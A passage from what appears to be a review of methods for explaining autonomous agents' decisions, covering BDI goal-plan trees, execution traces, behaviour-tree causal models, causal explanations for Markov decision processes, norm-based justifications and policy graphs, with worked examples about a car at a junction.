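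Winikoff and colleagues report that the algorithm's running time is proportional to N, so a large tree shouldn't be a problem for speed. The length of the answer is a bigger concern, because five factors are already a lot to explain a trip to the coffee shop. In two surveys, respondents valued the preferences most and did not favour answers that included links.

### "Why the shop and not the kitchen?"

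Winikoff's 2026 algorithm shortens the answer by using the foil as a filter. It uses only beliefs, goals and preferences, without the links, and removes what the action has in common with the foil:

1. It drops any goal that lies above both the action and the foil, along with that goal's condition.
2. It drops the reasons for choices the agent made before the paths to the action and the foil separated. It keeps the reasons for the choice at which they separated and for any later choices on the way to the action.
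3. It drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about this action found nothing surprising in the ones before it.

These rules leave out nothing when applied to "why the shop and not the kitchen?". The agent chooses between the shop and the kitchen at the root, so the only goal they share is getting coffee, which was already left out of the full explanation. The four remaining factors include Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the choice between the shop and the kitchen. The algorithm keeps it because it was a reason for the choice at the root.

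The filter is more useful further down the tree. Suppose Jo has a card and a colleague's card is also available, and Jo fetches the first of these and makes coffee in the kitchen. Winikoff gives six factors for "Why did you get your own card?", but only two for "Why did you get your own card instead of your colleague's?":

| Factor | Own card instead of colleague's? |
|---|---|
| I wanted to get kitchen coffee. | Dropped |
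| A staff card was available. | Dropped |
| Ann was not in her office. | Dropped |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Dropped |
| I had my own card. | Kept |
| I preferred my own card to my colleague's. | Kept |

The four dropped factors explain why Jo went to the kitchen, which Jo would have done with either card.

Miller noted that people often leave the foil unspoken. Winikoff handles this by finding every valid foil, working out the answer for each and combining the answers. A foil is valid if the agent could have started on it when choosing between options. For the question about Jo's card, going to the shop and going to the office are both valid foils, and contrasting the card with either brings back all the reasons for choosing the kitchen. The combined answer has all six factors, so the explanation is shorter only if the user names the foil.

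To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five and up to five children per goal. These settings were chosen to resemble a published tree with 22 nodes. Winikoff compared the full and contrastive explanations for each action and each of its valid foils. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter in two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

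This is good evidence that the answers stay short as trees grow, at least when the foil is explicit. But the test only counted factors, and the conditions in the random trees had no meaning, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm kept the right factors. Participants in Winikoff's own study didn't consistently prefer the shorter explanations.

### Asking a recording of the program

The tree shows what an agent could do, so an explanation also requires a record of what it did. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues produce this record with a technique from debugging. As a BDI program runs, their software records a trace of events, such as acquiring a belief, adding a goal, finding that a plan's condition holds, selecting a plan and performing an action. It saves only the changes to the agent's state, which slows the program much less than saving the entire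 state at every step, and a programmer can still reconstruct the state at any point.

To answer a question, the software starts at the event in question and follows a rule back to an earlier one. These are the main rules for Gwendolen, the BDI programming language that Koeman and colleagues used:

| Question | Where the rule leads |
|---|---|
| Why did you do this? | The agent selected a plan that contained the action. |
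| Why did you select that plan? | Its condition held, and something had happened that called for a plan. |
| Why did you believe that? | The agent perceived it, had the belief from the start or ran a plan that added it. |

The agent may be working on several intentions in turn, so neighbouring events in the trace can be unrelated. The software therefore numbers each intention and uses the number to trace back through the events that belong to it. It stops at a default point to keep the answer short, and the user can click on part of the answer to go further. In one example, a user who has asked why a robot lifted some rubble can then ask why the robot believed it was at position (5, 5). A dictionary written for each application translates the program's terms into ordinary language.

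For the junction, a Gwendolen programmer might write three plans in this order:

1. If the light is red, stop.
2. If the car ahead is stationary, stop.
3. If the light is green and the road ahead is clear, go.

When the light is red and the car ahead is stationary, the conditions of plans 1 and 2 both hold. By default, Gwendolen takes whichever comes first in the program, so the car runs plan 1, and the answer to "why?" is the red light. The trace records that both plans were available and that the car selected plan 1, a choice that an observation-rule-action tree doesn't record.

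Koeman and colleagues tried the software on a program for a drone that inspects oil rigs and has to choose a path between the rig's legs based on the wind and the acceptable level of risk. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to the drone's expert operators, but the operators didn't test them. The prototype also couldn't answer "why not?" questions.

In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari added contrastive questions to this kind of trace. In their main example, a household robot orders beer from a shop instead of taking one from the fridge. Their program finds the plan that led to the order and the most similar plan that includes taking a beer. It then lists the conditions that only the second plan requires, here only that there is beer in the fridge. Finally, it searches backwards through the trace for the event that made this condition false, and finds when the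 robot discovered that the beer had run out. Winikoff's algorithm would also report that there was no beer, but not when the robot found out.

Another example is a self-driving vehicle that turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. The plan for turning right requires the vehicle to have chosen the right-hand route, and the trace shows that it had abandoned that choice. This answer alone is almost circular, because it amounts to "I didn't turn right because I was no longer planning to." The useful reason is a report of heavy traffic, which appears earlier in the trace. The program can include that report only if the trace links the change of route to its cause.

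### Different answers for developers and users

A trace detailed enough for a programmer is far too detailed for a passenger. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, therefore propose three levels of explanation from the same log. Their example is a robot that brings its owner beer but must respect a daily limit. After the owner has reached the limit, the robot refuses another request. Each level explains the refusal differently:

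| Level | Audience | Why the robot refused |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Users | The request would have exceeded the daily limit. |
| Design | Designers | The robot was following its plan for handling too many beer requests, because it couldn't achieve the original goal. |
| Implementation | Developers | The program had created the goal "owner has beer", and the refusal belonged to the same intention. |

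Each level has its own set of events and an explanation function, which returns the events that explain a given event. The two upper levels also have a mapping function, which builds their events from patterns in the level below. For example, "plan selected" followed by "intention created" at the implementation level becomes "new intention" at the design level.

Yan and colleagues require that if one event explains another at the design level, the implementation events behind the first must also explain those behind the second. This would prevent a simplified answer from citing a connection that isn't in the log. Read strictly, however, the rules in their prototype break this requirement. At the design level, a new intention, which comes partly from the event "plan selected", explains an action, but at the implementation level only the creation of a goal can explain an action.

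Yan and colleagues tested the prototype by introducing bugs. In one case they removed the line that updates the robot's beliefs after a beer delivery, and the robot ordered more beer right after receiving some. The ordinary program output showed the repeated deliveries but not the reason for them. The new log showed that the robot had selected the plan for an empty fridge, which pointed to the missing update. In another case they removed the instruction to open the fridge. The log showed that taking the beer had failed, but not that the fridge was closed, because the log covered only the agent and not its surroundings.

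The prototype provides explanations at the implementation and design levels. The domain level, which a passenger would need, has been designed but not built, because someone has to specify the relevant events and causes for each application. Users also cannot ask why the robot didn't do something, and no users have tested the tool yet.

### Agents without a goal-plan tree

All these methods require an agent written in terms of goals and plans. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no tree of goals and plans for them to use.

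One response is to use a BDI program only for high-level decisions and leave tasks such as recognising objects to other software. Koeman and colleagues have systems of this kind in mind. This division would help in investigating the faulty radar from the previous section, which a surrogate would overlook. If the car had selected a plan for avoiding obstacles, the trace would show this, and an investigator would know to check the radar. But the trace would go back no further than the car perceiving an obstacle, so finding out why the radar reported one would require a different method.

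In a 2026 summary of their framework, Yan and colleagues suggest extending it to learned agents and agents that run on language models, and describing these agents in terms of beliefs and goals too. This might produce readable explanations, but if the agent doesn't choose its actions using those beliefs and goals, the description is another surrogate with the same faithfulness problem.

### Reasons that made no difference

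Even when an agent runs on a goal-plan tree, a reason in the explanation may have had no effect on the action. In the coffee example, the algorithm lists Ann's absence as a reason for going to the shop. Suppose Jo cares about quality above all else. The shop's coffee is better than Ann's, so Jo would have gone to the shop even if Ann had been in. The algorithm includes Ann's absence anyway, because it collects the condition of every unavailable option without checking whether the agent would have taken that option.

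Explanations that cite preferences can also mislead. When an agent takes one of two available options, Winikoff's algorithm reports that the agent preferred it. In a Gwendolen program with default settings, the agent may have taken that option only because it came first in the code. Labelling the goal "sone" avoids the mistake, because the algorithm reports no preferences for goals of that type, but whoever draws the tree has to know how the program chooses. Similarly, Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that if several plans were available, their trace may not show why the agent selected one of them, so they recommend recording the reason as well.

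The junction program has the same difficulty in a simpler form. The car stopped because the light was red, which was the condition of the plan it ran, but plan 2 would have stopped it even if the light had been green. A defender of this approach can reply that someone who asks "why?" wants to know what the car acted on, and the trace shows that correctly. A passenger who wants to know whether the car will move when the light changes is asking a different question. A developer can answer it by rerunning the program with a different belief about the light and seeing what the car does. Love and colleagues build this kind of test into the explanation by turning a robot's behaviour tree into a causal model.

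## The view that a cause must be tested against what would otherwise have happened

A path through a tree shows which conditions the program checked, but not which of them made a difference. To find that out, the reader has to change a condition and work out whether the agent would still have made the same decision. In the coffee example, Ann's absence made no difference if Jo cares about quality above all else.

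The test is difficult because changing one thing can change others. If a traffic light were green, for example, the car ahead would also move. A program needs a structural causal model to work out these effects, and someone has to provide that model. Love and colleagues get most of their model from the robot's control program.

### From behaviour tree to causal graph

An early method for behaviour trees answers "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node higher up the tree. For a car at a junction, the answer might be "I'm checking the light because I'm crossing the junction." The method can't explain why a robot didn't do something, or why it chose one action over another. To answer such questions, Love and colleagues give each node of the tree up to three variables:

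- E is true if the node ran.
- r is the node's result: success, failure, running or, if the node didn't run, invalid.
- d is the action that the node chose. Only action nodes have this variable.

A program can then draw arrows from causes to effects by following the rules that every behaviour tree obeys:

| Arrow | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| A node's E to its r | A node returns a proper result only if it runs. |
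| An action node's E to its d, and its d to its r | The node chooses an action only if it runs, and the result depends on the choice. |
| A parent's E to its first child's E | The first child runs whenever the parent does. |
| A node's r to the E of the next node on its right | A sequence moves on only after a success, and a fallback only after a failure. |
| The children's r to the parent's r | A sequence succeeds if all its children succeed, and a fallback fails if all its children fail. |

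These arrows cover only the program, so engineers also have to specify how it interacts with the world. For each node that checks a condition or performs an action, they list the variables it reads, the variables it can change and the actions it can choose. They also provide a "state model", which describes how things in the world affect one another.

The engineers don't have to write equations for the robot's choices, because the software can rerun a node with different inputs and record what it does. This is a big advantage over a surrogate, which can only estimate how the agent would have behaved.

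Variables can change while the tree is running, so the graph has a separate copy of each variable for each stage. Otherwise, if a node read the car's speed and then changed it, the speed would be a cause of itself. With separate copies, one arrow leads from the old speed to the decision and another from the decision to the new speed.

The software also records every change in the state variables, along with the result and action of each node that runs. To answer a question about an earlier decision, it replays the record up to that moment and then changes variables. A user can go further back by asking why a reported cause had the value it did, because the state at the start of one tick is the state at the end of the previous tick.

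### A three-node tree worked by hand

Here is a smaller control program for the junction than the one in the introduction:

```
Sequence: cross the junction
├─ Check: is the light green?
└─ Go: drive if the road ahead is clear, otherwise wait
```

The car stays where it is unless "Go" chooses to drive. The light is red and there is a stationary car ahead. The three nodes have seven variables between them:

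| Variable | What determines it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E(Sequence) | The root always runs | True |
| E(Check) | The first child runs if its parent runs | True |
| r(Check) | Success if the light is green, failure if it is red | Failure |
| E(Go) | In a sequence, runs only if the node on its left succeeded | False |
| d(Go) | Drive or wait, depending on the road; nothing if the node didn't run | Nothing |
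| r(Go) | Invalid if the node didn't run | Invalid |
| r(Sequence) | The first result among its children that isn't a success | Failure |

A passenger asks, "Why didn't you drive on?" In formal terms, the fact is that d(Go) is "nothing" and the foil is that d(Go) is "drive". The search keeps only the variables that can influence d(Go), which leaves the light, the road and the first four variables in the table. It then changes them one at a time:

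| Change | What "Go" does |
|---|---|
| E(Sequence) or E(Check) becomes false | Nothing |
| r(Check) becomes invalid | Nothing |
| The road becomes clear | Nothing, because the node still doesn't run |
| The light becomes green | Waits |
| r(Check) becomes success | Waits |
| E(Go) becomes true | Waits |

No single change makes the car drive, so the search moves on to pairs of changes. Three pairs work, and each combines a clear road with a change to the light, to r(Check) or to E(Go). The first pair gives the explanation a passenger would want: "I didn't drive because the light was red and the road was blocked. If the light had been green and the road clear, I would have driven."

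The other two pairs describe the same obstacle from inside the program, which is more useful to a developer. In one, the check would succeed while the light is red, which would require a faulty check. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their search makes may themselves be implausible, although the effects of each change follow the causal model.

So far, the state model has no link between the light and the road. Suppose an engineer adds one, assuming the car ahead is waiting for the same light. Turning the light green now makes the check succeed and clears the road, so this one change is enough to make the car drive. The search stops there and reports only the red light.

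If the assumption is right, this answer is shorter and better. But if the car ahead has broken down, the passenger will wrongly expect to set off when the light changes. The search works correctly either way, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

### How well the search works

If the model is right, every explanation the search returns is valid, because the search has checked that the change produces the foil. The search also returns every explanation of the smallest size that works. However, the number of combinations rises steeply with the number of variables the search has to change together.

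Love and colleagues tested the search by running a behaviour tree twice, changing one variable at the start of the second run. If the robot behaved differently, they asked for an explanation at the first point where the runs diverged and checked whether the changed variable was among the reported causes. They did this with randomly generated trees and with a simulated robot that runs a memory exercise, in which a person has to repeat a sequence of items. The robot's tree had 33 nodes and its state model had 26 variables, which produced a causal graph with 177 nodes and 406 arrows.

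| | Random trees | Memory exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,800 | 200 |
| Behaviour differed | 687 | 196 |
| Search found the changed variable | 687 | 196 |
| Average number of explanations | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Largest number of explanations | 14 | 37 |
| Slowest answer | 0.37 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

The search should get a perfect score if the causal model is correct, because changing one variable was enough to alter the robot's behaviour and the search tries every single-variable change that could matter. The model was correct in these tests because it used the same rules as the simulation. The results are good evidence that the software works and is fast enough for conversation, but they don't show how well it would work with an engineer's imperfect model of a real street or a real patient.

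A more practical problem is that there can be too many explanations. In the memory exercise, questions averaged nearly 19 explanations each when the simulated person had no memory, whereas Miller found that people want one or two causes. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the list, for example by keeping only variables for which any other value would have changed the outcome. They haven't yet tested the explanations on users.

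They also compared the search with two language models, which received the same information, including the state model and the full record of events. The better one, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, named the changed variable in at most 53% of its explained runs. The other, Phi-4, reached at most 20%, and with the simpler of two prompts it cited variables that didn't exist in 188 of 190 runs. Both models are small and old, so this is poor evidence about the best current ones. Even a better language model wouldn't guarantee that its answer matched the robot's program, whereas the search guarantees this as long as the causal model is right.

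### Explaining the calculation behind a decision

Many agents choose actions by calculating which one is likely to turn out best. A Markov decision process is a standard model for this. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. The agent's policy specifies which action to take in each state. The best policy follows from an equation for the value of a state:

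V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) treats this calculation as a structural causal model. The probabilities and rewards are variables, and the equation determines the values and therefore the action. The paper's program can change a reward, redo the calculation and check whether the agent would have acted differently. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and analyses how accurate it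 is when there is too little time to try every change.

There are two causal models because there are two kinds of question. One model keeps the policy fixed and changes the agent's situation, which gives answers of the form "I did this because of where I am." The other keeps the situation fixed and changes the rewards or probabilities, which gives answers like "I did this because of how the world works."

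### One decision, several kinds of explanation

Their main example is a robot in a small grid with four goals. At one point it can go left or right, but it may slip, so neither direction leads to a certain goal. Left leads to goal 1 (a reward of 80) with a probability of 0.4 and to goal 2 (−50) with a probability of 0.6. Right almost always leads to goal 3 (−40), with a 1% chance of goal 4 (100). Ignoring discounting and the small cost of each step, the calculation is:

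```
Left:  0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (−50)     =   2
Right: 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100  = −38.6
```

The robot goes left. The program can explain this in several ways, depending on which variables it treats as possible causes:

| Kind of explanation | What the program varies | Why did the robot go left? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward at each goal | The rewards at goals 1 and 3 |
| Transition | The chance of each outcome | The chances of slipping on the left and on the right |
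| Value | Nothing; it ranks possible futures | The prospect of reaching goal 1 |
| State | The robot's situation | Its location, and the fact that it was not at a repair point |

The answer about state comes from a variant of the example in which the robot earned a small reward for repairs.

The causes in the reward explanation are easy to check by hand. Nashed and colleagues let each reward vary between −100 and 100. Cutting the reward at goal 1 to −100 brings the total for going left down to −70, so the robot would go right. Raising the reward at goal 3 to 100 would also make it go right. Cutting the reward at goal 2 to −100 only reduces the total for going left to −28, which is still better than the −38.6 for going right. The reward at goal 4 is already at its maximum. Therefore, only goals 1 and 3 provide causes.

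This result depends on the range that Nashed and colleagues chose. If rewards could fall to −150, the reward at goal 2 would also be a cause, because the total for left would drop to −58. A program can only test the alternatives that its designers allow, so it may miss a cause even if its model of the agent is perfect.

For the value explanation, Nashed and colleagues rank possible futures by how much each contributes to the total, without applying their definition of a cause. Goal 1 contributes 32 and goal 2 contributes −30, so goal 1 comes first even though goal 2 is more likely. This ranking is much faster than a full causal test when the robot has to look many steps ahead, but it is only an approximation.

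An explanation can also expose a badly designed goal. In the variant with a reward for repairs, the reward at goal 1 stopped being a cause of going left, because the robot planned to stay at a repair point and collect the repair reward repeatedly. An engineer who expected the robot to head for goal 1 would see from this that something was wrong.

### Sharing responsibility between causes

When the red light and the blocked road are each enough to make the car at the junction stop, Love and colleagues' search returns them as one joint cause. Nashed and colleagues can report them as two separate causes because they use a formal definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows the program to change other things before testing each cause.

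To test the red light, the program removes the car ahead. The self-driving car still stops, so removing the car ahead isn't enough to explain any change. The program then turns the light green as well, and the car drives on. The red light therefore counts as a cause. Its responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

where |W| is the number of other variables that had to change. Here only one did, so the red light's responsibility is ½, and the same test gives the stationary car ½. A cause that makes a difference by itself has a responsibility of 1.

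Nashed and colleagues' main algorithm, MeanRESP, averages scores of this kind over the alternatives it tries. In the robot example, the reward at goal 3 scores 0.55 and the reward at goal 1 scores 0.30, so a short answer could mention only goal 3. The scores are closely related to the Shapley values that Omeiza used to select causes, but the main difference is that MeanRESP gives less weight to scenarios further from what happened.

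### What the method guarantees

Nashed and colleagues prove that a set of variables has an exact MeanRESP score above zero if and only if it meets their definition of a cause. Exact MeanRESP is therefore sound and complete for that definition, in the sense used in the introduction.

The exact version quickly becomes too slow because each extra variable doubles the number of sets to consider. A faster version tries a random sample of alternatives. It remains sound, because a variable gets a positive score only if the program finds a scenario that meets the definition, but it can miss causes. If the true responsibility is ρ, the chance of missing the cause after n independent samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ten samples, this bound is about 0.1% for a cause with a responsibility of 0.5 and about 60% for one with a responsibility of 0.05. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find the main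 causes to explain to a passenger, but an investigator looking for a minor contributing factor would need many more samples.

The causal graph is exact if the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. For an agent with no such limit, the program has to cut the calculation off and remove any loops, so the graph is approximate. The state explanations avoid this problem because they only require looking up what the policy would do in a different situation.

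Even an exact explanation covers only the choice of action, not its result, so the program can explain why the robot went left but not why it slipped. For an agent controlled by a neural network, the program can still change the inputs and measure the output. But the rewards and probabilities are no longer available in a form people can understand, so the explanations have to be about the agent's situation.

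### Which explanations people preferred

Nashed and Goldman asked 189 people in the United States and Canada to watch three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After a manoeuvre such as a lane change, each participant ranked seven explanations of it. Four came from the causal method, one for each kind in the table above, and three came from older methods, which pick out important variables by rules of thumb. All seven used the same template, "The car did this because…"

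| Place | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Joint 1st | State (causal method) and value (causal method) |
| 3rd | State (older method) |
| Joint 4th | Reward (causal method) and transition (causal method) |
| 6th | Reward (older method) |
| 7th | Transition (older method) |

Participants preferred the causal method's version of every kind of explanation that both methods could produce. Their preferences were much the same across age groups and genders, and didn't depend on how often they drove.

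The kind of information in an explanation also mattered a great deal. People preferred an older method's explanation about the car's situation to a causal explanation about rewards or probabilities, so passing the causal test is evidently not enough to make an explanation appealing.

The causal method may also have succeeded because its explanations were more complete, as one of the published examples suggests. The older method's explanation was that the car had moved to the right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car would have hit something in the left lane in about two seconds, and that the right lane was empty. The second explanation is clearly better, but it also gives three facts instead of one. The study measured which explanations people liked, not whether they could predict the car's next move. Every explanation in the study gave a reason, so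 the study compared ways of choosing a reason and doesn't show whether people prefer causal explanations to plain descriptions.

### Explanation trees that grow through time

The causes of a decision often have earlier causes of their own. In *Causal Explanations Over Time*, Dhami and Kersting (2025) build an explanation as a tree by asking "why?" again about each cause they find. Their method extends Structural Causal Explanation, an earlier algorithm that worked only for a single moment.

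Their first example is an imaginary patient called Hans, whose health is below average. The causal graph has an arrow for each direct influence, with a weight that is positive or negative. Older people are less healthy, so the arrow from age to health is negative, while the arrow from nutrition to health is positive. Health also depends on health a year earlier. The program builds the tree as follows:

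1. It checks that the question is valid, which here means that Hans's health really is below average.
2. It finds the direct causes of his health this year, including any from the year before.
3. It labels a cause "because" if it pushed his health in the direction it went, and "although" if it pushed the other way. It can also label the strongest cause "mostly".
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each cause that isn't already in the tree.
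5. It stops at a chosen depth, or earlier if there are no more causes to follow.

Part of the resulting tree looks like this:

```
Health this year: low
├─ mostly because health last year was low
│   ├─ because health two years ago was low
│   ├─ because age last year was high
│   └─ although nutrition last year was good
├─ because age this year was high
└─ although nutrition this year was good
```

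The same reasons apply in both years, so the program covers both in one sentence saying that Hans's health has been consistently low, mostly because it was low the year before. It reports a change only when the reasons change, as they do for his nutrition. Users can limit the tree to the strongest causes or to the path between two chosen variables.

This tree can show several causes for one event, unlike Foldvik's event tree, because the outcome is at the root and the causes branch out below it.

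The program can also build the tree forwards, following the arrows from causes to effects, to explain an action by its expected consequences. For example, a game character might head for an enemy because doing so makes a collision more likely in the next step. Such an explanation resembles a purpose, but it comes from the causal graph rather than the agent's goals, so the character may not have intended any of the consequences.

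Dhami and Kersting call these explanations causal, but their program never changes a variable to see what would happen. They say that "why" in their method is not directly connected to counterfactuals. At the junction, the program would list both the light and the car ahead, and would not detect that removing either one would make no difference. Dhami and Kersting accept that an explanation needs a causal model, but their program reads its answers from the model without testing them.

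### Three graphs for one game character

Dhami and Kersting also applied the method to a character in CoinRunner, a simple two-dimensional game. They programmed this character, the "Killer", to collect a power-up, use it to destroy an enemy and then head for the goal. They added a small chance of other behaviour and recorded 500 runs frame by frame.

The character's behaviour depends on what is left on the board, so Dhami and Kersting learned a separate causal graph for each stage of the game: with both the power-up and the enemy present, with only the enemy, and with neither. They used three methods. Lasso is a form of regression that sets weak influences to zero. VARLiNGAM fits a linear model of how the variables change over time and infers the direction of influence from the shape of the random noise. Granger causality counts one variable as a cause of another if its past values help to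 predict the other. Dhami and Kersting then assumed that the resulting graphs were causal.

The three methods gave different answers to the question "Why did the character run into the goal?":

| Method | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Lasso | It was heading for the goal. |
| VARLiNGAM | Mostly because it was heading for the goal, but also because it had killed the enemy and the game wasn't over, although it had collected the power-up. |
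| Granger | Mostly because it was heading for the goal, but also because there was a gold coin. |

All three give the same main reason, which is true but nearly repeats the question, and their other reasons differ. Only VARLiNGAM identified that the character's program sends it to the goal once the enemy is gone. But VARLiNGAM also presented the power-up as a reason against going to the goal, when collecting it was a step on the way there. The gold coin is probably irrelevant, because this character wasn't designed to collect coins.

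The forward-looking explanations contain a stranger mistake. According to the VARLiNGAM graph, colliding with the enemy makes a power-up more likely in the next frame. Nothing in the description of the game suggests that this is possible. In the other two graphs, the main consequences are a higher score and the enemy's death, as one would expect from the rules of the game.

Dhami and Kersting offer the game as a demonstration and don't measure how often the explanations are right. It is still a useful warning because the true reasons are known. If a neural network were trained to play the same game, nobody could look up the rule about the enemy, and a user who saw only one of the three answers would have no sign that the others differed. The method also assumes that each cause has a roughly linear effect, so it would handle a condition such as "head for the enemy only if you have the power-up"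 poorly. Learning a separate graph for each stage avoids this problem, but only if someone already knows the stages.

### Where the causal model comes from

These errors come from learning the causal model from recordings, which is the least reliable way to get one, so they are not an argument against testing causes. A behaviour tree is the program that controls the robot, so Love and colleagues can be confident about how one node affects the next. Likewise, a Markov decision process is the model the agent uses to decide, so the rewards and probabilities used in the calculation are known.

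The agent's model of the world can still be wrong. Suppose the robot in the grid overestimates the chance of reaching goal 3 if it goes right. Nashed and colleagues' explanation would correctly cite this false estimate as a cause of going left, because the estimate determined the decision. An investigator would want to know about the estimate, but a passenger might mistake it for a fact about the road.

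Love and colleagues' state model is riskier, because it comes from neither the robot's program nor its calculations. If engineers leave out a link, the search can't find any cause that acts through it. If they don't know which variables a node reads or changes, they can connect the node to all of them, but the search has far more combinations to try. The missing link at the junction changed the answer from one cause to two, and the passenger couldn't tell which model the car was using. Love and colleagues suggest learning the state model automatically, which would save work but bring back the problem of the three graphs.

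Some researchers try to do without a fixed causal structure. In *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) simulate many alternative versions of events and look for causes in them. They still need a model that predicts how each version would unfold. Any claim about what would otherwise have happened depends on such a model, because the record contains only what did happen. A statement such as "We are stopping at the junction" doesn't need one, since a passenger can check it by looking out of the window.

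## The case for explanations that name no cause

In research on self-driving cars, a non-causal explanation usually describes only the car's action. Omeiza's template is "We are" followed by the action, "without reasons".

This template is the same for ordinary driving, near misses, collisions and emergencies, but the templates for answering "why?" vary. After a near miss or a collision, for example, the answer must also include the road rule that someone broke. "We are stopping" assigns no blame, so it is a better log entry, at least until an investigator has worked out who was at fault.

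A description can also show that the car has detected something. Suppose a cyclist is waiting on the left while the car stands at a red light. The cyclist doesn't affect the decision to stop, so Love and colleagues' search would rightly leave the cyclist out. But a nervous passenger may want to know whether the car has detected the cyclist, and "There is a cyclist on our left" answers that. A plain list of the checks the car ran can also reveal what it failed to check. The car in the introduction, for example, never checks the road ahead when the light is red.

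Sometimes a description is enough to act on. Omeiza and Kunze suggest that a car could continuously send an operations centre an estimate of the error in its position. If the error grew too large, whatever the cause, an alarm would sound and the car could park safely.

The main argument for bare descriptions is that none of these uses requires a causal model. But the descriptions are only as accurate as the sensor data, and a passenger can't learn from them what would get the car moving again. Omeiza's thesis defines an explanation as information that gives a reason or part of a reason. The thesis lists "We are stopping" as one type of explanation, but it doesn't fit that definition, so "report" might be a better name.

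Other answers do give a reason, but it is a rule or a purpose rather than an earlier event. It is harder to say whether these answers name a cause.

### Answers that cite a rule

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that explains its choices by the rules it follows. In their example, the robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one of them, but it could walk out with the other without paying. It has two rules, written in a logic with operators for time:

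```
1. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
2. F (leave ∧ holding(o))
```

G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", while o stands for any item on sale. Rule 1 forbids leaving with anything the robot hasn't bought, and rule 2 tells it to leave with everything. The program measures how badly each course of action breaks a rule by counting items:

| What the robot could do | Items stolen (rule 1) | Items left behind (rule 2) |
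|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Take both and pay for one | 1 | 0 |
| Take both and pay for neither | 2 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

No option satisfies both rules, so each rule has a priority and a weight. If the rules have the same priority, the program multiplies each rule's violation count by its weight and picks the option with the lowest total. If their priorities differ, satisfying the lower-priority rule never justifies breaking the higher-priority one. Rule 1 has the higher priority here, so the robot won't steal. Its best options are to buy the glasses or to buy the watch, and it buys the glasses. If the priorities were equal, with a weight of 1 for rule 1 and 2 for rule 2, the robot would get the lowest total by taking both items and paying for one.

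When someone asks "why?", the program first checks that the question's premise is true, and then whether anything else was possible. If so, it constructs an alternative course of action and compares the violations:

| Question | What the program finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | The premise is false. | I bought the glasses. |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | The robot couldn't afford both. | It was impossible for me to buy everything. |
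| Why did you buy the glasses? | Buying the watch would have been just as good. | I could have avoided it without breaking more important rules. |
| Why didn't you leave with everything? | The robot would have had to steal. | I could have, but that would have broken more important rules. |

The user can then ask what the robot would have done instead, which rules that action would have broken, and why it would have been worse. Winikoff's algorithm would give a worse answer about the glasses, that the robot preferred them, when the two options tied.

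Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people transcripts of such conversations. Some participants read the full answers, some read vague ones such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", and others read answers that barely translated the logical formulas into English. The full answers scored highest for clarity and for how well people felt they understood the robot's decisions. They also earned more trust than the barely translated answers, but not significantly more than the vague ones (p = 0.06). The study measured whether people felt they understood the robot, not whether they could predict its next choice. Every version appealed to rules, so the results don't show how rules compare with other kinds of reason.

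"Because the law requires it" names a cause when it explains the shopping robot's decision. If a programmer deleted rule 1, the robot would leave with both items, so the rule made a difference to what it did. But a car that has learned to imitate human drivers may have no rule about red lights in its program. Deleting the rule from that car's observation-rule-action tree would change the explanation without changing how the car drives. The same sentence can therefore give a cause for one agent and only a justification for another, and a passenger can't tell which from the wording.

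Even for the robot, the method assumes that the agent always chose the best course of action under its rules. A robot that stole the watch because of a bug could list the rule it had broken, but the program cannot answer "why?" when the alternative would have been better. The method also assumes that every action has a predictable result. On a real road, each alternative could have many outcomes, and the program would have to compare them all.

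### Answers that cite a purpose

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, object that Omeiza's tree leaves out both the timing of decisions and the car's objectives. They instead use a method from *Intention-aware policy graphs*, by Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), who designed it for agents whose programs nobody can inspect. "Why?" can mean either what caused an action or what the action was for, and the method answers the second question. Asked why they put a pot on the hob, a cook would say that they want pasta, not that the pot was full and the hob was free.

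A researcher builds the graph from recordings of the agent. Each node is a state, described in terms such as "at the line, light red". Each edge is an action together with the state that followed it, and has a probability estimated by counting:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor on the right is how often the agent chose action a in state s. The second is how often that action then led to state s′.

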